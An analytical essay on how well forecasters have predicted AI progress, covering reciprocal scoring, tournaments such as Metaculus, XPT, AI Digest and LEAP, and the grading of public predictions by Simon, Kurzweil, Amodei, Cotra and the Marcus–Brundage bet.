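ForecastBench provisionally scores forecasts on open questions from forecasting sites by their distance from the latest crowd forecast, then replaces that score when the question resolves. Questions about a catastrophe in 2100, or about what would have happened under a different policy, won't resolve in time. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward effort on such questions. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate and pays each person according to how closely their forecast matches the other group's median. Forecasters who expect the other group to work hard and look for the truth do best by doing the same.

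The researchers tested this on ten questions that resolved within weeks, such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The Brier group competed for prizes based on the Brier score, the reciprocal group competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and the control group had no accuracy incentive. On the main measure, where more negative is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, based on each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did somewhat worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61) but still beat the control group.

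Those questions had plenty of public data, so the experiment can't show that the method works for the distant future. A second study came closer to the method's intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020, but they badly underestimated deaths in 2021. Their median forecast was about 110,000, and the country had recorded nearly 317,000 by late September.

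The method rewards agreement, whether or not the consensus is right. A forecaster with private information therefore has an incentive to ignore it unless the other group is likely to have it too. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy: if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams help when the fact is in an obscure article, but not when it concerns an unreleased model that only its developer's staff have seen. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey after the COVID-19 study, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although the average difference was small.

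In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless recommend the method for long-range scenarios and for judging how informative a question is. An organiser could use it to score the forecaster's estimates that a catastrophe is 24% likely with an autonomous research project and 4% likely without one.

The choice of panel would matter a lot. If the 2022 tournament had scored superforecasters against one another on the Olympiad question, the best answer would have been about 2.3%. Someone who privately believed 20% and said so would have received a penalty of (0.20 − 0.023)² = 0.03, whether or not an AI won the gold medal.

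## What forecasting tournaments show

Four forecasting projects have resolved enough questions about AI to show which kinds of indicators people can predict. Two, a tournament on Metaculus and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, collected most of their forecasts before ChatGPT's release. The other two, AI Digest's survey for 2025 and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, cover the period since.

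### Opposite errors on Metaculus

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI questions from Metaculus, with cash prizes and horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Some of the other 42 weren't due yet, so the results lean towards short-range forecasts.

The questions covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, the number of new papers in parts of machine learning, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. To look for bias, Prieto checked where each outcome fell in the community's range. If forecasts are unbiased, about a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of the range. A statistical test over all 69 questions showed no departure from that pattern, but errors in different subjects had cancelled out. When Prieto separated the subjects, benchmark scores had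 risen faster than the community expected, while hardware and paper counts had grown more slowly. Economic indicators also came in a little low, though chance could explain that.

The finding that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress is more reliable than the findings from the other questions. Prieto considers the possibility that AI gets better at tests faster than it affects the world, but doubts that some of the other questions measured AI progress at all. Several hardware questions used the TOP500 list of supercomputers, most of which run numerical simulations and don't train AI. The number of papers posted in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Some of the worst hardware misses also came from a temporary jump in graphics-card prices, when pandemic shortages coincided with demand from cryptocurrency miners.

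The tournament's average logarithmic score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, where a higher score is better. The comparison is a little unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for Metaculus. Within the tournament, though, Prieto found no link between a question's score and the time from its closing to its resolution. Questions with more forecasters didn't score better either, at least in the range of 25 to 100 people. An earlier, smaller set of Metaculus questions on AI was answered by some of the site's top forecasters and by AI safety experts. Its 11 numerical questions averaged 1.766, either because those people were better forecasters or because the questions were easier.

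The community was also overconfident in one direction. When a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were well calibrated, outcomes would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made and debated forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the scores AI reached on three benchmarks.

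| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

With the Olympiad gold medal included, the average probability given to the four outcomes was 9.7% among superforecasters and 24.6% among experts. All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so the forecasts are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

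The same people were far too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were $4.50 and $3.50. So general caution about new technology doesn't explain their errors in forecasting AI.

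Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Since the superforecasters did worse on AI, they presumably did better on other topics. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extrapolated the trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there is only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change baseline, and it did not beat the trend. Anyone who publishes a crowd forecast of a benchmark should therefore print the extrapolated trend beside it.

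The correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy therefore did not show whose views on long-run risk to trust, which the organisers had hoped it would. This is a fairly weak test, because only a handful of the questions concerned AI and the participants differed little in overall accuracy. More questions, including the one about Nick Bostrom, resolve in 2030, when it will be possible to check whether eight-year forecasts are more informative.

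In another experiment, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of several benchmarks in 2021, and the results showed a similar divide between types of forecaster. The forecasters expected the best MATH score to reach 12.7% by mid-2022, but it reached 50.3%. Their forecast was also too low for MMLU (57.1% against 67.5%) but slightly too high for a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate interference (70.4% against 66.6%). The MATH record came out on the day the question resolved, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the forecast look much better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the experiment's second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated.

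### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly recruited through X and its own newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were not a representative sample of opinion. Epoch AI published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios.

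| Indicator | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
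| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rises to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear rating rises to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI's persuasion rating rises to high | Medium | 40% chance | No answer (category removed) |
| OpenAI's model autonomy rating rises to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
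| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.38% or 0.45% | 2% | About 0.625% |

The figures in brackets are the starting values after OpenAI announced o3, which happened while the survey was open. The two values for public concern are averages over different months of 2024.

The next table gives the median forecast's skill over no change on the four percentage benchmarks.

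| Benchmark | Error of median forecast | Error of no change | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.1 points | 25.9 (9.2 after o3) | 73% (23% after o3) |
| Cybench | 20.0 | 47.0 | 57% |
| OSWorld | 12.6 | 48.1 | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 0.7 | 38.7 (16.7 after o3) | 98% (96% after o3) |

By the AI Futures Project's figures, 275 of the leaderboard's 413 entrants predicted after o3, so the revised starting values are the fairer baseline for most of them. Using those values removes most of the apparent skill on SWE-bench Verified. All four results are still positive, but a forecast of no change is easy to beat when scores nearly always rise.

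The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because the median before o3 was about 30% too low, the median after it was about 10% too high, and the combined group's forecast was almost exactly right. The 24% starting value also came from OpenAI's test of o3, whereas the outcome came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was 18.7%. The OSWorld forecast has a worse problem, because the maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the test participants had forecast scores for was no longer the same by December.

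Participants' forecasts missed by more on Cybench than on any other benchmark. Some participants ignored the trend and reasoned from how hard the tasks looked. Others wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Any forecast of a published score includes a guess about what companies will publish.

The three ratings that resolved all rose. The median forecasts had Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. Their average was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. Three decisions by one company are too few to judge anyone's skill. Most of the error came from the rating that includes biological weapons. Many participants argued that models would not help experts invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the rating could also rise if a model gave enough help to people with only basic training,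 and participants wrongly doubted that models would do so.

The revenue question used a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on an outdated August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The companies' combined revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion if applied to the later figure, so the outdated baseline may explain two-fifths of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8 in a year.

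Forecasters, however, overestimated how much public concern would rise. The median forecaster expected it to at least quadruple, but it rose by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Predicting no change would have been five to eight times as accurate. Epoch AI suspects that many people picked a small round number.

Participants could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained the outcome about 86% of the time on RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench, but only 58% on revenue. Fewer than half of those who answered each question gave a usable range, and all the ranges for a question were checked against the same outcome, so these figures mostly show which results surprised people.

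The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the survey results "would naively indicate" that AI is on track to reach human-level machine intelligence in 2030, since the group was about right on benchmarks and its median date for that milestone was 2030. The inference is indeed naive, because if accuracy on benchmarks supported a person's date, it would support both earlier and later dates. People who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be chance.

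People who disagree about when human-level AI will arrive can still make the same benchmark forecast, because they interpret the scores differently. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Erdil doesn't have to expect scores to rise more slowly than Lifland does, because he thinks they are weaker evidence about real work. Asking more questions about benchmark scores won't settle that disagreement, but asking about the work itself might.

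AI Digest has repeated the exercise for 2026 and added questions about how much AI speeds up people's work. Entries closed on 25 January, and the forecasts are for the end of the year, so the full results are not yet available.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began its own panel, LEAP, in June 2025 and plans to survey it about once a month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, which drew on 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. They receive about $2,000 a year, and there are prizes for accuracy. The questions come with detailed resolution criteria, but the organisers had to drop one about AI in school lessons because too many people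 misread it.

People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 28% of the expert respondents but only 14% of those invited. Reweighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the results.

The panel's benchmark forecasts have proved too low. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a score of 94% by September 2026. Todd, who had joined the panel, had forecast 97% for 2030 but only 32% for the end of 2026.

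Todd admits that one of his mistakes was thinking about scores in percentage points. On a typical benchmark, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. The usual correction is to extrapolate the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. That correction alone would not have been enough, because a forecaster would also have had to predict that progress would speed up. On Epoch AI's tests, the best FrontierMath score rose from about 18.7% to 40.7% during 2025, a gain of 1.09 in log-odds. Another year at that rate leads to 67% at the end of 2026.

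The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached the 33% forecast for 2030.

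The apparent four years of progress in a few weeks came from a hard section with only 15 problems, as a reader of the announcement pointed out. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the best models before it had solved one each. A model that solves such problems 20% of the time would get five or more right on about one set in six. Todd later gave the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, or eight problems, which is much harder to attribute to luck. A benchmark this small is still a poor choice for a forecasting question, since each problem is worth almost seven points.

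### Time horizons and AGI dates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports on a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. In one question, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's median and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

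The experts may have been following an out-of-date trend. If the horizon doubled every seven months, as METR had first estimated, 1.5 hours in April would become about 3.4 hours by the end of December, which was the median expert forecast. METR's newer estimate, a doubling time of just over four months, gives nearly six hours, and Todd forecast six. Both estimates come from 50% horizons, so applying them here assumes that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate.

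The same survey asked when a model would reach 8 hours at 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters expected less of AI than experts did in the 2022 tournament, but here they expected more. They also changed their minds faster. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will have affected society by 2040, superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 moved up by 0.39 and experts by 0.20. Superforecasters may not always be too cautious about AI.

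The Institute reports a median AGI date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To count as AGI under the question, a system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of LEAP's panellists must agree that such a system exists. A footnote in the same announcement describes a different standard, "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

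The headline date of 2050 is also conditional. It is the median date if the panel agrees before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The implied chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, though a reader who sees "2050" will probably assume an even chance. The experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so the overall chance would pass 50% around 2057. These overall chances are approximate, because the medians of different answers may come from different people.

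AI Digest's participants gave a median forecast of 2030 for a standard that sounds stricter, since it covers every task. Their better record on benchmarks is only a small reason to take them more seriously than LEAP's experts, because neither the 2022 tournament nor AI Digest's own survey found that accurate short-run forecasters held distinctive long-run views.

If a panel decides whether AGI exists, the question will resolve, but forecasters must predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. Such questions are also hard to report accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers found that it had misdescribed one. In February 2026, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to another summary, which had called superforecasters "bullish" about AI overtaking them on that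 forecasting test. Good Judgment, which maintains the list of superforecasters, thought the full report was much less clear-cut. By July, according to the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems had probably drawn level with superforecasters, which is short of overtaking them.

### What has resolved outside the benchmarks

LEAP also asked what share of American work hours would involve help from generative AI. Todd reports that most panellists expected about 4% at the end of 2025, which was too low, as the actual figure was 5.7%. The survey had shown them a starting value of 2%, but the economists who produced that figure later revised it, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1% for November 2024. If the 5.7% comes from the same series as the 4.1%, panellists overestimated growth, because they expected use to double and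 it rose by about 40%.

Revenue again beat the forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, and Todd notes that it had reached $100 billion by July. The panel may also have underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems chosen in 2000, of which people had solved one) by 2040. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. The 60% forecast wasn't bad, but hardly anyone expected a solution so soon. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

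A question about regulation shows how much precise criteria can matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts and superforecasters gave an even chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Institute kept the question open because the criteria, set in advance, covered only initial releases, and both models were already out.

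Todd concludes from results like these that almost everyone has underestimated AI. But judging LEAP this early favors that conclusion. A score of 94% in 2026 proves that a forecast of 75% by 2030 was too low, but no score in 2026 could prove it too high. The median expert also expected AI to assist with 18% of work hours by 2030 and self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips. Nobody will know until 2030 whether those forecasts are too optimistic. Todd does include one correct forecast of slow change, that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

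### Accuracy by type of indicator

The table shows the direction of the errors so far.

| Indicator | Metaculus, to 2023 | 2022 tournament | AI Digest, 2025 | LEAP, so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low | Too low | Two close, two too low, one too high | Too low |
| Hardware and paper counts | Too high | – | – | – |
| Revenue and other economic measures | Slightly too high | – | Much too low | Too low |
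| Company risk ratings | – | – | Too low on biology | – |
| Use of AI at work | – | – | – | Too low |
| Public concern | – | – | Much too high | – |

Forecasters have been most accurate on benchmarks with a recent score and a deadline about a year away, as in the AI Digest survey. They have been much less accurate over several years, because a steady error in the growth rate compounds. But AI Digest's participants also followed AI unusually closely, and progress sped up after the survey ended, so the short deadline may not be the only reason their forecasts were accurate.

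In all four projects, forecasters mostly underestimated benchmark scores. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few advances in language models raised most of the scores. Adding a few points to every forecast would also be a mistake. In 2025, the SWE-bench Verified score finished below the median forecast, and the forecasters who had adjusted most after o3's jump on FrontierMath guessed too high.

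Outside benchmarks, forecasters' errors have no common direction. In a single survey, they underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, and both results surprised them more than most of the benchmark scores did. Such questions are harder partly because the data are worse. The questions about revenue and work hours both started from numbers that turned out to be too low.

For anyone choosing indicators of danger, the most worrying results are those for Cybench and OpenAI's biological rating. AI Digest's participants took AI risk more seriously than almost any other group of forecasters, but Cybench was their largest miss among the benchmarks, and the biological rating was the only one of the three resolved ratings that they thought unlikely to rise. Their forecast for RE-Bench, which is relevant to automated AI research, was nearly exact. The biosecurity experts who expected an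 AI to match top virologists only after 2030 also underestimated progress. These records give little support to a safety plan that depends on several years' warning of hacking or biological capabilities, though two examples don't establish a rule.

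## What past predictions and public bets show

Organisers of forecasting tournaments write the rules before anyone answers. But most public predictions about AI come from speeches, books and blog posts, so graders have to decide, often decades later, what the author meant. They also have to check that a prediction could have turned out wrong before they score it.

### Herbert Simon's deadlines

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with his fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the lecture's four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and one would write music that critics valued. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer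 programs, "or of qualitative statements".

The chess prediction was clear but wrong. The best programs of 1968 were well below master level, according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), so its exception about the rules was irrelevant. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, forty years after the lecture.

The theorem prediction also failed by 1967, though its wording still makes it hard to score. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The theorem is clearly important, but Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, so the AI systems helped prove it but did not discover it.

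Whether the music prediction came true depends on how many critics must approve of the music. Simon mentioned in the same lecture that a computer at the University of Illinois already composed music and "a competent judge" had found it aesthetically interesting. If one judge is enough, the prediction was nearly true before he made it.

The psychology prediction, as the blog quotes it, could hardly fail, because psychologists had always theorised in qualitative statements. In the published lecture, however, "qualitative statements" is followed by "about the characteristics of computer programs". That narrower claim was testable and turned out to be false. A grader who relied on the shortened quotation would mark it correct.

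Simon graded his own predictions generously. When a computer scientist emailed him to ask for the source of the chess prediction, he called all four "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). That grade is defensible only if we score the predictions on direction and ignore their ten-year deadline.

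In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". Although this prediction is much broader than the music one, it is easier to grade, because a single job that no machine could do in 1985 makes it false.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. To compare them, Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the median if it came from a group of experts. He left dates for partial or superintelligent AI unchanged. The data are public, so other people can check these choices, but the procedure treats dates for limited and superhuman machines as answers to the same question.

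The experts often differed by fifty years, so many had to be badly wrong whenever AI arrived. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The researchers also tested a popular theory that experts expect AI just in time to save them from dying, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

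Armstrong and Sotala found the same pattern in the 15 predictions that had already failed, and suggested that newer ones might suffer from the same errors. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a twenty-year prediction can't fail until it is twenty years old, so most of the failures were old predictions, and the other 80 weren't due yet. Someone who said in 2010 that AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting it for 2026–2035, which looks much more reasonable now than it did in 2012.

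They also distinguished progress that needs only work and money from progress that needs new ideas, because it is harder to predict when the second kind will happen. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis. They thought a proof probably wasn't close because the problem was so old, and the proof took another 14 years. They were right to recommend very wide error bars for such problems.

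### One book, three grades

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made detailed predictions for 2009. Two reviews that he commissioned marked 102 of 108 predictions (94%) and 127 of 147 (86%) correct. Nine volunteers graded 172 statements from the book much less favorably. Of their 531 assessments, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and 11% were of statements they couldn't classify. The usual summary that Kurzweil was 42% right combines the first two groups. Leaving out the unclassifiable statements raises the figure to 48%.

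The graders disagreed on how many predictions there were. One statement was that people would harvest unused computing power on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. Volunteer projects were harvesting idle computers by 2009, but whether they matched a brain depends on which estimate of the brain's capacity one uses. A grader who splits the statement into two predictions can give credit for only the first, while one who treats it as a single prediction has to give the whole statement one grade. The volunteer graders were also lenient about dates, accepting anything that had come true by 2011.

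Even if everyone agreed on the 42% figure, it would be hard to interpret. It would be a poor score for predictions that computers would get faster, but an excellent one for predictions as specific as the supercomputer claim. Nobody asked other people in 1999 to predict the same things, so there is no baseline for comparison.

### Tasks that researchers put dates on

AI Impacts, the group that judged the Atari prediction, also helped run the 2016 survey that the prediction came from. The survey asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, though each person answered for only a few. Here are six of the tasks.

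| Task | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Probably 2020 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2024 | About 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a good grade | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Late |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |
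| Provide phone banking without annoying customers more than people do | 2024 | Too vague |

The predicted date for the Putnam math competition was 25 years too late. In November 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's exam, on which the best student had scored 90. Laundry, the only one of these tasks that needs a body, was also the only one that took longer than predicted. The banking prediction can't be graded without naming a bank and surveying its customers. The essay prediction is only slightly easier to grade, since teachers differ on what deserves a good mark, but by 2023 the models wrote well enough that this disagreement hardly mattered.

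### Ninety percent of whose code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The first prediction has an exact percentage and a latest date of September 2025, but Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant.

Amodei's prediction was wrong if he meant all the code that programmers write, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as missed. In October 2025, Amodei said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. A year later, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The filing supports his claim about the level but not the date, because it doesn't show when the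 share first passed 90%.

A share of "contributions" may also differ from a share of lines, and neither is quite what Amodei predicted. He was describing the world to a foreign-policy audience, so "the code" most naturally means everyone's code. On that reading his prediction was wrong, though he saw earlier than most people where his own company was going.

The AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published a few weeks after Amodei's remark, is easier to grade because it includes numerical predictions. Its authors expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, for example, but the best score at the end of that year was 80.9%. The project graded its 2025 predictions early in 2026 and found that measurable progress was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario and that most of its qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, two years of the scenario would take about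 three. But the pace could change, and the scenario describes one path without giving the probability of others, so this grade can't show whether the authors were overconfident.

### Ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies how fast AI is advancing, named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. In August, she checked these predictions early in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

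| Area | About 80% | Status in August | About 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-standard film of over ten minutes | Not met |
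| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make an excellent long text game or visual novel | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad problem is the only one of the ten that an outsider could have graded with confidence. Several AI systems got perfect scores in July. The journal paper was the hardest to grade. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several readers doubted that the agents could explain their work well enough to write the paper. Cotra judged the forecast "beaten in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

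That decision affects her score. Suppose that by December four of the easier tasks have been completed and none of the harder ones. Her average Brier score would be (4 × 0.04 + 0.64 + 5 × 0.04) ÷ 10 = 0.10. If the paper counts as completing one of the harder tasks, her score worsens to 0.16.

The *Slay the Spire* forecast also changed between the two posts. In January the AI had to match "a top player", but in August it only had to match one who had played for 50 hours. AI had done neither, so the change didn't affect the result. Cotra also calls the *Pokémon* forecast "falsified" because AI had managed the task, although she had given it an 80% chance of succeeding. She seems to have treated all ten forecasts as claims about what AI can't do.

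Her numerical forecasts are easier to check. In Planned Obsolescence in January, she gave a median forecast of 169 for the best Epoch Capabilities Index score at the end of 2026, up 15 points from 154. By November the best score was 174, up 20 points. That fits her impression in August that progress on the tasks was 30–50% faster than she had expected, though the comparison is rough because Epoch AI re-estimates the index's scale.

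In the 2025 survey, she forecast AI companies' revenue at about $17 billion, but the outcome was $30.5 billion. She then noticed that she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which was close to $17 billion. She concluded that this match was luck, since she had only multiplied the survey's starting value by a growth rate, and she counted the forecast as a miss.

### The ten-task bet

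Someone who bets against a forecaster has a reason to study the wording before anything happens. The terms in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* list ten tasks:

- Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
- Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
- Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts.
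- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
- Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction.
- Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
- Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
- Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

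Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage have a bet on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Even if AI can do the first six tasks, Brundage needs it to do two of the last four to win, and the pair describe those four as the limits of the most proficient humans.

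In an ordinary bet at these odds, Brundage would need a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000 ÷ 22,000). The 54 people who had answered the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* by early 2025 gave him a 17% chance. But both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result affects only which charities benefit. They write that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, but that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

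The bet deals well with the problem that has kept the Metaculus question on weakly general AI open, because a task counts even if nobody has tried it, as long as AI could do it for about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Brundage can't lose just because no company wants to use AI to write obituaries. The drawback is that the judges, whom the two men choose together, must decide whether AI could have done tasks it was never given, and they have "broad discretion" to do so.

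This also limits what Marcus's own count can settle, as does the fact that he is one of the bettors. On 2 September 2026, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026), he put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero", and he repeated the next day that he knew of none. He was counting successes he had heard of, whereas the judges have to decide what is feasible.

Mathematical results from the following months make zero harder to defend. The proof-conversion task now requires a system to convert all 20 papers, from different areas, using only results that are in existing libraries of formal mathematics or that it can reach from them with limited extra reading. AI systems that write machine-verified proofs of famous conjectures must be fairly close to this, although formalising one's own proof may be easier than formalising someone else's. Requiring a perfect score is also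 demanding, since a system that converts 97% of papers correctly would get all 20 right only 54% of the time.

Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had published nothing about its system's failure rate, which the judges would need to know. He thought the results might be a real step towards AGI, or a clever but narrow use of proof-checking software.

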